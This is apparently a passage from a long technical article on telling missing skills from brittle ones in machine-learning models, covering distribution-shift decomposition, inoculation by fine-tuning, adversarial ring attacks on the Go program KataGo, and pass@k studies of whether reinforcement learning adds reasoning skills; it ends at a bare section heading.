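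In a hospital study, SHIFT helped trace a model's drop in performance to inconsistent data rather than to a missing or brittle skill. The model predicted which patients would soon return to hospital, and it did worse at a second hospital. The number of emergency visits best explained the drop, both for the change in inputs and for the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The researchers found that the two hospitals produced this number differently. After they corrected this, changes in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

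The second stage's results need careful interpretation because SHIFT keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless a test rules it out. With little data, the tests rule out few variables, so the list of possible explanations grows. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing a minimum group size that leaves at least 100 cases in the group.

### What the coverage term leaves open

A large coverage term means that many errors occur where training examples are scarce, but the model may still have the skill those cases require. Suppose a model adds three-digit decimal numbers perfectly, and a tester gives it a set in which half the sums use three-digit numbers and half use six-digit numbers. If it fails every six-digit sum, its error rises from 0 to .50, and the coverage term accounts for the whole increase. Now suppose the tester replaces the six-digit sums with sums in base 16, and the model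 fails those too. The terms are the same in both cases, although the first failure suggests a brittle skill and the second a missing one.

DISDE can't distinguish a missing skill from a brittle one because it uses only features and errors, which don't show whether the rule that gives the right answers in training also covers the new cases. The table's remedy, collecting more of the rare cases, suits base 16 but may do little for a brittle skill, as Shintani found when adding three-digit layouts to the training data.

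The result also depends on which features the analyst chooses. For example, Shintani's model failed at familiar sums when each number had an extra leading zero. If the features describe the text of each sum, the sets with and without the extra zeros don't overlap, so S doesn't exist and DISDE gives no result. If the features are just the two numbers, the sets are identical, so S equals both of them and DISDE assigns the whole drop to the changed-relation term, even though the right answers haven't changed. The drop occurs because the model reacts to the leading zeros, which these features leave out.

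This suggests that DISDE would be more useful for diagnosing brittleness if the analyst chose features that fully determine the right answer and left out everything else, such as layout and wording. If the rule hasn't changed, a large changed-relation term then means that something irrelevant is affecting the model's answers. This works for addition, where the two numbers and the base determine the answer. No list of features fully determines whether someone is employed, so a large term there may instead reflect missing information, as it did with education in Maryland.

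### Applying the method to language models

DISDE requires labelled examples from the training distribution, which outsiders rarely have for leading language models. Even a developer with all the training data has to decide which stage of training counts as P. Pre-training text is mostly continuous prose rather than questions with labelled answers, so a developer can use it to measure the model's error in predicting the next word, but not its error on the task.

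A shared distribution is also hard to find for text. A classifier can often tell exam questions from web pages by their format alone, so π(x) is close to 0 for almost every training case and close to 1 for almost every target case. S then depends on a few unusual texts, which makes the estimates unstable. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that language models cope with mild changes in input but may fail abruptly after severe ones, such as a move to highly specialised jargon. The method is therefore likely to fail when a developer most needs a diagnosis.

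Researchers can avoid these problems by studying only fine-tuning, where they control the data. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned 81 models on real users' prompts and tested them on prompts from later months, other groups of users or other places. For each test, they also trained a comparison model on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the original models lost 73% of the comparisons on average. A slightly worse answer counts as a full loss, so this figure doesn't measure how much worse the answers were.

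Seegmiller and Preum also measured how far the prompts had changed, but they didn't divide the drops in performance by cause. They treat the shift as a change in inputs, but the preferred answer to the same prompt may have changed too, because the answers in their data came from various OpenAI models over about a year. All the models of each type started from the same pre-trained network, so the experiment can't show whether pre-training had already covered the new prompts.

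Singh and colleagues applied the first stage of SHIFT to a small language model that flagged toxic comments, representing each comment as a list of 768 numbers. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on comments that mentioned women than on the rest, but they used SHIFT to find a group in which a change in inputs lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. The second stage requires variables that people can interpret, and people can't interpret the 768 numbers. The researchers therefore read the comments, with help from GPT-4o, and found that those in the affected group more often discussed politics, society, race and identity.

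The method is easier to apply when a language model stands in for survey respondents, because each simulated person has a known profile. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) adapt DISDE to separate errors caused by the wrong mix of people in a simulated panel from errors in the answers the model gives for them. If a panel contains too many young city dwellers, a company can give them less weight. If the model also overstates how much such people would pay, reweighting won't correct that, and the company needs answers from real customers. But the method compares simulated people with real people, not the model's training data with the data it encounters in use. It can show that the model misjudges young city dwellers, but not whether its training text contained too little about them.

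A developer with access to the training data could use a simpler feature than the text. For trivia, this could be the number of matching training documents, counted as Kandpal and colleagues did. The coverage term would then measure how much of a drop comes from questions about rare facts. No comparable count exists for skills that involve applying a rule, such as addition.

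## Testing with a small amount of extra training

A tester who can't count the relevant examples in a model's training data can train the model on a few more and see what changes. If a model that fails at base-16 sums gets them right after a hundred examples, a deep inability didn't cause its earlier failure. But this test doesn't show whether the examples taught the model the skill or elicited one it already had.

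### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) developed this idea into a method for studying challenge sets, which are tests that researchers design to expose models' weaknesses. They called it inoculation, likening the added examples to a vaccine. The method requires an original dataset on which the model does well and a challenge set on which it does badly.

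1. Train the model on the original data and measure its accuracy on both test sets. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.
2. Divide the challenge set into a small training portion and a test portion.
3. Fine-tune the model on the small training portion. Stop when its accuracy on held-out examples of the original kind has not improved for five passes through the data.
4. Measure its accuracy on both test sets again.

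The stopping rule uses original examples for two reasons. It uses up no further challenge data, and it shows whether the model is forgetting its first task. If O₀ and C₀ are the original and challenge scores before fine-tuning, and C₁ is the challenge score afterwards, the share of the gap that fine-tuning closes is:

(C₁ − C₀) / (O₀ − C₀)

If a model scores 75% on the original test and 55% on the challenge, and extra training raises its challenge score to 73%, the training has closed 18 points of the 20-point gap, or 90%. The formula doesn't count any loss on the original test, so a tester also needs to report the original test score after training.

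Liu and colleagues describe three clear outcomes. If the gap closes and the original score doesn't drop, they conclude that the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to a fundamental weakness of the model. If the original score drops, the two datasets must conflict, for example because one contains clues to the answer that the other doesn't. Results can also fall between these cases.

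### What a hundred examples changed

Most of their experiments used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two networks, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, on MultiNLI, a large collection of such pairs. They then fine-tuned both networks on five challenge sets that other researchers built.

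| Challenge set | What it contains | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed, original score kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap nearly closed, original score kept |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words, such as "ordets" | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change in either score |
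| Numerical reasoning | Sentence pairs about quantities | Gap closed, original score fell |

After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on both word overlap and negation. Fine-tuning helped much less with spelling errors. ESIM reads whole words, so it may not recognise a misspelled one. But a version that also processed each word letter by letter showed a similar trend, which suggests that the problem goes beyond recognising words. The length result is less informative because ESIM's score on that challenge was only 2.5 points below its original score, so there was little for fine-tuning to improve.

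On the numerical problems, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the other network with 750, although the builders of the challenge set had concluded that such models could not reason about numbers. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the networks arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of these had the label "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. Three simple rules based on patterns like this are enough to score over 80%. For example, one pair states that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and then that he has less than 750 pounds. The second sentence follows from the first, but a model that relies on the words "less than" would call it neutral. Learning such rules would also explain why the networks got worse at ordinary sentences.

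A reading test with a misleading sentence added to the end of each passage produced a similar pattern. After extra training on 400 examples, a network called BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap but lost 7% on the original test. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, which hurts performance on unaltered passages.

Liu and colleagues warn that the method needs a fairly even mix of labels. One challenge set, on antonyms, contains only contradictions, so a model could get a perfect score after fine-tuning by answering "contradiction" every time.

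### What the outcomes imply for missing and brittle skills

The distinction between a missing skill and a brittle one concerns what the model learned, not whether the dataset or the model is at fault. A skill can be missing because the data lacked it or because the network could not learn it, and a skill can be brittle for either reason too. Each outcome of inoculation is therefore compatible with both a missing skill and a brittle one.

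| Outcome | If the skill was missing | If the skill was brittle |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closes, original score holds | The examples taught a skill that was easy to learn | The examples extended the skill to new inputs |
| Neither score changes | The examples were too few or unsuitable, or the network cannot learn the skill | The network cannot easily extend its rule to these inputs |
| Original score falls | The model learned a shortcut instead of the skill | A rule suited to the challenge displaced the old one |

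The word-overlap failure is a clear case of brittleness, because adding "and true is true" to a sentence doesn't change what follows from what, and the networks handled the sentences well without it. The same is true of misspellings, at least where the intended word is obvious. Yet inoculation gives opposite results for these two challenges, so on Liu and colleagues' reading the word-overlap failure comes from a weak dataset and the misspelling failure from a weak model. This helps in choosing a remedy, because adding data is promising for word overlap but doubtful for misspellings. Inoculation doesn't identify which skills were brittle, which required looking at the task itself.

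Extra training can also close the gap when a failure looked like a missing skill. For example, GPT-3 added nearly perfectly after Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked sums, but we can't tell from this whether it learned to add from those sums or already had most of the method and only needed to see it laid out.

When the extra training doesn't change the model's performance, the evidence is even weaker. Failure after several hundred examples doesn't show that training on ten thousand would also fail. The failure may also depend on the kind of example, since examples with worked steps can teach a procedure that answers alone don't.

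### Controls that separate teaching from eliciting

If a little extra training data removes a failure, METR would call the failure spurious, but the data may have either taught the model the skill or elicited one it already had. Three controls help to determine which.

One approach is to vary the number of added examples. Liu and colleagues used nested samples, in which each smaller set was part of the next larger one, so that changes in accuracy reflected added examples rather than a different selection. If accuracy jumps after ten examples and then levels off, the model probably learned something simple, such as the answer format or which of its existing rules to apply. If accuracy climbs steadily over thousands of examples, they are more likely to be teaching the skill itself.

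A quick gain from a small amount of extra training suggests that a skill was brittle rather than missing, because a few labels carry little information. A label that picks one of three options carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 100 labels carry at most about 158 bits, roughly as much as 20 characters of plain text stored at eight bits each. That is enough to choose between rules that a model can already apply, but very little for specifying a complicated new procedure. The labelled sentences also carry information, and a sum with every step written out carries far more than a label alone. However, 158 bits are also enough to specify three shortcuts about "more than" and "less than", so a quick gain may mean that the model learned a shortcut rather than revealed a skill it already had.

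Testing on variants left out of the fine-tuning can expose such tricks. A tester who has fine-tuned a model on "and true is true" could add a different irrelevant phrase to the test sentences. For the reading test, the tester could move the misleading sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning. For base-16 addition, the fine-tuning examples could contain only two-digit sums and the test only four-digit ones. If the improvement disappears, the model learned something about the form of the examples. If the improvement remains, the model either already had the skill or learned it from the examples, and this control doesn't show which.

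To do that, the tester can give the same dose to a comparison model known to lack the skill. For base 16, this could be a model with the same design and training, except that the developer had removed everything about that number system from its data. Let T be the accuracy of the model under test and K that of the comparison model, with 0 and 1 marking the scores before and after the dose. The gain that depends on earlier learning is then:

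(T₁ − T₀) − (K₁ − K₀)

Suppose a small amount of extra training raises the tested model's score from 5% to 90% and the comparison model's from 5% to 25%. The extra training alone accounts for about 20 points of the tested model's gain, and the other 65 depend on something it had learned before. If both models rise to 90%, the extra training is enough to teach the skill, so the tested model's improvement is not evidence that it already had the skill.

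This control is the most informative, but it also takes the most compute, since it may require training a second model from scratch. A small or randomly initialised network takes less, but it lacks many skills besides base 16, so it could improve slowly because it processes the question poorly rather than because it hasn't learned hexadecimal digits. Even a well-matched comparison leaves some doubt about what the tested model had learned before the extra training, because it may have learned only the letters A to F and not how to carry at sixteen.

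### High accuracy that did not generalise

In *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) applied inoculation on a larger scale. They assembled 36 datasets, each testing one aspect of language understanding, such as negation, puns or spatial reasoning, and converted them to the sentence-pair format. Their main model was RoBERTa, a language model already trained on four large collections of sentence pairs. They fine-tuned it separately on each dataset with 10 to 1,000 examples per label.

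The model reached high accuracy on about 64% of the datasets as the amount of extra training grew. On 25%, including deductive reasoning, it did not improve significantly. Judged by accuracy alone, most of the missing skills seemed easy to teach.

Chen and Gao also trained a version that saw only the second sentence of each pair. This version can't work out how the two sentences relate, so it resembles a comparison model that lacks the skill. Both it and the full model scored high on a third of the datasets, so the second sentences in those datasets must contain clues to the answer, and high accuracy there is poor evidence of reasoning. On another 31%, the full model did well and the restricted one did badly, which makes it more plausible that the full model has the skill.

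To test whether the skills generalised, they divided each dataset into a simple half and a hard half. They measured the difficulty of an item by how much the input helped a model find the right label:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ f′[x](y) − log₂ f[∅](y)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) compares the probabilities that two models assign to an item's correct label y. The first, f′[x](y), comes from a model trained on complete items and given the input x. The second, f[∅](y), comes from a model trained with blank inputs, which can learn only how common each label is. An item scores 1 bit if the input raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2, and −1 bit if the input lowers it from 1/2 to 1/4. A lower score means the item counts as harder.

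After inoculation, the model reached 90.9% on relational knowledge, meaning knowledge of how people and things are connected. It did much worse on the divided data.

| Trained on | Tested on simple items | Tested on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Simple items | 83% | 38% |
| Hard items | 53% | 98% |

The model had not learned relational reasoning as a general skill. If it had, training on either half should have helped with the other. Accuracy stayed high in every combination on only 22% of the 36 datasets, and it failed to carry over between the halves on 58%.

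The way Chen and Gao divided the data may exaggerate the failure. Hard items are those where the input tends to push a model towards the wrong label, so a clue that works in the simple half may point the opposite way in the hard half. A model trained only on hard items would learn the reversed clue, which could explain why it scored 98% on them, more than the model trained on simple items scored on simple ones. The reversed clue would still be a shortcut, but people rarely meet a collection of only hard items. Chen and Gao also kept the best of several runs, so the scores are on the high side. A fairer test of generalisation would use new wording or new kinds of relationship, with simple and hard items mixed as in ordinary use.

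### Putting the instructions in the prompt

A simpler test puts the missing information, such as the rules of base 16, into the prompt without changing the model's weights. If the model still fails, missing information can't be the only cause, and the tester can look at how the model carries out the procedure. The test is quick and works on models that outsiders can't fine-tune.

Developers often give AI agents files of written instructions for a type of task, such as editing a spreadsheet. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 607 tasks, with and without human-written instructions. Averaged over all the tasks, the instructions helped every model a little. The researchers then selected 103 tasks on which stronger models benefited clearly more than weak ones. On these, the instructions raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered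 the score of the small model Gemma-4-E4B by 8.8.

Yang and colleagues read the records of the three weakest models on those 103 tasks. In 86% of the runs that still failed, the model had broken a requirement stated in the instructions. The stronger models' gains serve as a control, because they show that the instructions contained enough information for a capable model.

This makes missing information an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. The exact percentage deserves less weight because the researchers chose tasks where weak models benefited less, so the figure doesn't apply to instructions in general. Instructions can also contain many requirements, and a run that breaks one may fail for another reason. Knowing how often successful runs broke a requirement would help show whether the broken requirements caused the failures.

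Judging by the records, the most common problem was tool use. Some agents stopped after one or two tool calls, and some treated a file format such as xlsx as a program they could run. Others mistook an example in the instructions for the task itself, did only part of what the instructions required, or never checked the result.

Part of the problem was how people had written the instructions. Yang and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi-K3, rewrite them with guidance on these four problems, and discarded any version that gave away the answer. The scores of the three weak models rose by between 5.1 and 14.1 points, with Gemma-4-E4B going from 2.9% to 17.0%. A model that follows a requirement in one wording but not in another is brittle at following instructions. However, the rewriter had seen the task and may have done some of the planning for the weaker model, so clearer wording may not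 account for all of the gain. Other failures remained after the rewriting, such as runs in which the model corrected a script as instructed but never ran it again. Further rewording may not fix that, and fine-tuning on complete examples would be a sensible next test.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

The board game Go provides the hardest test of these ideas. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any person, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and a few hundred per move are more than enough for superhuman play.

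Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of the program and learned from its own moves, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Amateurs could beat the attacker, so it was not a strong player.

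The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it fails to do so. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the ring is captured. The weakness is simple enough for people to exploit. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

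Other strong Go programs had the same weakness. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that a network which passes information between neighbouring points might learn to count a group's empty points by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for groups that branch like a tree. Around a ring, the same points could be counted repeatedly, making the group look safer than it is. Large rings in danger of capture hardly ever arise in normal games, so training would have done little to correct the error.

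At this stage, judging large rings looked like a missing skill. Training had included almost no positions with large rings, and even enormous amounts of search did not reliably lead to success. The natural remedy was to add such positions to the training.

In December 2022, KataGo began training with 0.08% of its practice games starting from positions where a ring attack was under way. This mix was meant to leave its ordinary play unharmed. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. Judged by that result alone, inoculation had succeeded, because a small amount of extra training had removed the failure.

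But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring but carried out the attack slightly differently. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this work with later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They report that retraining the attacker raised its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the computation used for the defence. They don't say how much KataGo searched when the attacker reached 92%, and the ring attacks whose settings they list won less often.

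| KataGo's defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, June 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 4,096 | 75% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
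| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues used the nine rounds to try to exhaust the variants. In each round, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. By the end, KataGo could reliably beat every earlier attacker as long as it searched a little. But the last attacker still won many of its games, with about a quarter of the computation used to train the defence. Another attacker, which started from an early version and had never met the intermediate defenders, won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The training therefore made KataGo harder to beat, particularly when it searched more.

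The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original KataGo, which had no defence against rings, won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. This corresponds to a drop in the original score in an inoculation test.

The added data turned what looked like a missing skill into a brittle one. KataGo now judged some rings correctly and others badly, although the same rules of capture apply to all of them. The new attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it. These differences are minor to a person, and the defence is still to capture the inner group before the ring is captured. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learned did not carry over smoothly from one variant to another.

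As with addition, the diagnosis depends on how broadly one defines the skill. If the skill is judging which groups will survive, it was brittle from the start, because KataGo did it superbly except around large rings. This broad definition explains why adding similar positions might never be enough, while a narrower one, judging groups around large rings, explains why adding positions helped at all.

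The Go experiments also tested untrained variants much more harshly than inoculation normally does. The researchers trained a program to search for whatever KataGo still got wrong, rather than preparing a fixed set of new positions. The program's wins show how easily the weakness can be exploited, but not how many ring positions KataGo misjudges. A defended version might judge nearly all of these positions correctly and still lose most games to an opponent that steers towards the exceptions.

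### What might cause the weakness

If Wu's explanation were complete, a network that can compare distant points directly should do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which passes information directly between all parts of the board. They trained it from scratch through self-play until it beat professionals in two of three games. A retrained ring attacker won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never trained against this program, still won 2.5% at 512 visits. A much deeper transformer or another design might still solve the problem.

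Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always plays an opponent with the same strength and habits as its own may have no reason to explore unusual positions. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one. They propose training against a more varied population of opponents or finding attacks with less computation, since producing attackers took 18 times as much as training the defence.

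Later results complicate both explanations. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, a network that alternates layers that process neighbouring points with transformer layers that cover the whole board. On 24 games from the original ring attack, the probability of a successful attack was 70.44% against a conventional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet's error in recognising ring patterns was also less than half as large. The choice of network can therefore reduce the weakness, although switching entirely to a transformer did not remove it.

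Both of Ju and colleagues' networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play. The conventional one was still highly vulnerable, so self-play can't be the only cause. Large endangered rings are rare in human games too, so a plausible common factor is that the training data contained too few of them. ResTNet's improvement is encouraging, but it was measured on a fixed set of games by the original attacker. KataGo's first defence also stopped that attacker, and the extent of the remaining weakness became clear only after the attacker was retrained.

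## Repeated sampling as a test for a hidden skill

Repeated sampling tests a model without changing its weights, whereas a success after fine-tuning may come from the new examples. The tester gives the model the same problem many times and checks whether any of the attempts is right. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token partly at random.

### The chance of at least one right answer

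The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 92.5% chance of at least one success in 128, so a model that scores near zero on first attempts may still have the skill. Even after 128 failures in a row, the success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Testing more problems narrows this range. If the model fails all 128 attempts on each of 100 similar problems, its average success rate on them is at most about 0.02%, at the same confidence level.

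Testers have to estimate pass@k because they don't know p. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) make n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the c successes. Their estimate for one problem is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Putting p = 10% into the first formula gives only 41%, and that simpler method's results are too low on average. The estimator is right on average if the attempts are independent, which they aren't if an agent can read its earlier failures. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be fairly large relative to k, or the estimate will be unstable.

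Chen and colleagues used the measure on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The best temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, depended on the number of attempts. For one small version of Codex, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A tester who keeps the temperature meant for single attempts may therefore miss a rare skill.

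### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

Pass@k is central to a dispute over whether RL teaches reasoning models new skills. RL on problems whose answers a program can check sharply raises these models' scores on first attempts, but it reinforces only attempts that succeed, so the model must first find a right answer by chance. Suppose the base model, which has not yet had this training, solves a problem on 2% of attempts, and the trained model solves it on 80%. The base model would still have about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. One side argues that if the base model matches the trained model at large k across a whole benchmark, RL made existing skills reliable without adding new ones.

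In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Most of their mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 billion to 32 billion weights. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led at small k, but the base models generally overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

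They also followed one 7-billion-weight model through its training.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two scores can move in opposite directions because, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* explains, a benchmark's pass@k curve is the average of the curves for its individual problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt scores 5% at k = 1 and 99.9% at k = 128. A model that has a 90% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems, and never solves the rest, scores 54% at k = 1 and 60% at k = 128.

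*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses occur because training can commit a model to a common wrong approach before it has sampled the rare right one. In Yue and colleagues' training runs, the model attempted each problem in groups of eight. With a 2% success rate, all eight attempts would fail 85% of the time, leaving no correct attempt to reinforce.

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by distillation, which means it had learned from a stronger model's written solutions. It beat its base model at every k, so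 the test can detect an improvement that persists under repeated sampling.

Some of their claims are too strong. They write that base models consistently overtake trained ones on every benchmark, but on MATH500 all six RL methods they compared ended slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256. The largest lead was 1.2 points, or six of the 500 problems. They also conclude that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, partly because the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, but they checked this on only two problems.

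A smaller experiment supports the main finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before a short period of RL and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%. The test before RL did not show this because it recorded only the model's single most likely answer.

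### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some of the base models' success at large k may be luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with a version of it trained by RL. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME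 at every k up to 1,024. The base model could not have memorised the 2025 problems, because they appeared after its training cutoff.

There was no clear advantage on MATH-500 or AMC23, where the base model reasoned correctly within a few attempts, or on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. A much smaller language model judged the reasoning, and it may have made mistakes even though Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its judgments by hand.

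Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school problems their base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, five of the six clear cases had a sound solution. Luck can't explain most of these successes, though six problems are too few to be sure about the AIME.

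Wen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more common, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. But the proof applies only if the base model already produces some correct reasoning, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. The theorem therefore explains how RL could make correct reasoning reliable, but not how it could introduce reasoning that the base model never uses.

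### Problems that only the trained model solves

Other researchers have found problems that a model solves only after RL. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 32-billion-weight model trained on several subjects stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME at every k tested. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during RL, while the model lost the ability to solve others, so the average can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on harder benchmarks.

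A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of 1.2%. A base model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts would fail all 256 about 28% of the time, and would then probably succeed at least once in a second batch of the same size. Some problems would therefore appear "newly solvable" without any training, and sampling the unchanged base model again would show how many. The rise in the overall score is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on selecting problems by their earlier failures.

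Outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 for several model families after a teacher supplied guidance on problems near or beyond the models' limits and RL reinforced it. The teacher adds information, as in distillation, so this doesn't show that RL alone would have raised pass@256. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains in pass@128 only when pre-training had covered the tasks lightly and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

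The evidence supports a limited version of Yue and colleagues' claim. In mathematics, which pre-training covers heavily, short RL seems mostly to make existing skills reliable. Longer training, harder problems or other tasks might give a different result.

### Agents with a search tool

An agent that uses tools can fail because it gets too few attempts or too few steps within each attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, vary both. Their PASS@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of interaction, here searches of a small document collection. They define three terms:

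- An agent's capability boundary at T is the set of problems for which PASS@(k,T) stays above zero as k grows without limit.
- Capability expansion occurs if the trained agent's boundary includes a problem that the base agent's boundary doesn't.
- Efficiency improvement occurs if both agents can solve a problem but the trained one is more likely to do so in a single attempt.

The second budget matters for what Zhai and colleagues call bridge questions, such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating a single search may never be enough. The researchers also used comparison questions, which need two independent searches, and mathematics problems without a search tool as a control.

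One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model was trained by RL on 200 search questions, and another was trained to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts. On the two search tasks, each attempt allowed up to five searches.

| Task | Base agent | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
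| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the base agent did slightly better on the first attempt (36.3% against 33.5% for the RL agent), but the RL agent moved ahead as k grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do. Both agents gained little after the second search, so the improvement didn't come from longer chains of searches.

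The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. The RL agent gained five bridge questions and lost one, and if the two agents were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Imitation training changed the mathematics score by five problems, although it included no mathematics. The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger, because nine bridge questions were solvable only after RL and one only after imitation. However, that comparison rests on one full training run of each kind.

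The result also doesn't meet the paper's definition of capability expansion, which requires that the base agent could never succeed. An agent that fails 64 times could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to RL giving more weight to strategies the base agent already had. If those strategies could solve the five new questions, the base agent would eventually have solved them too, and its capability did not expand under the paper's definition.

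### With unlimited attempts, every skill is present

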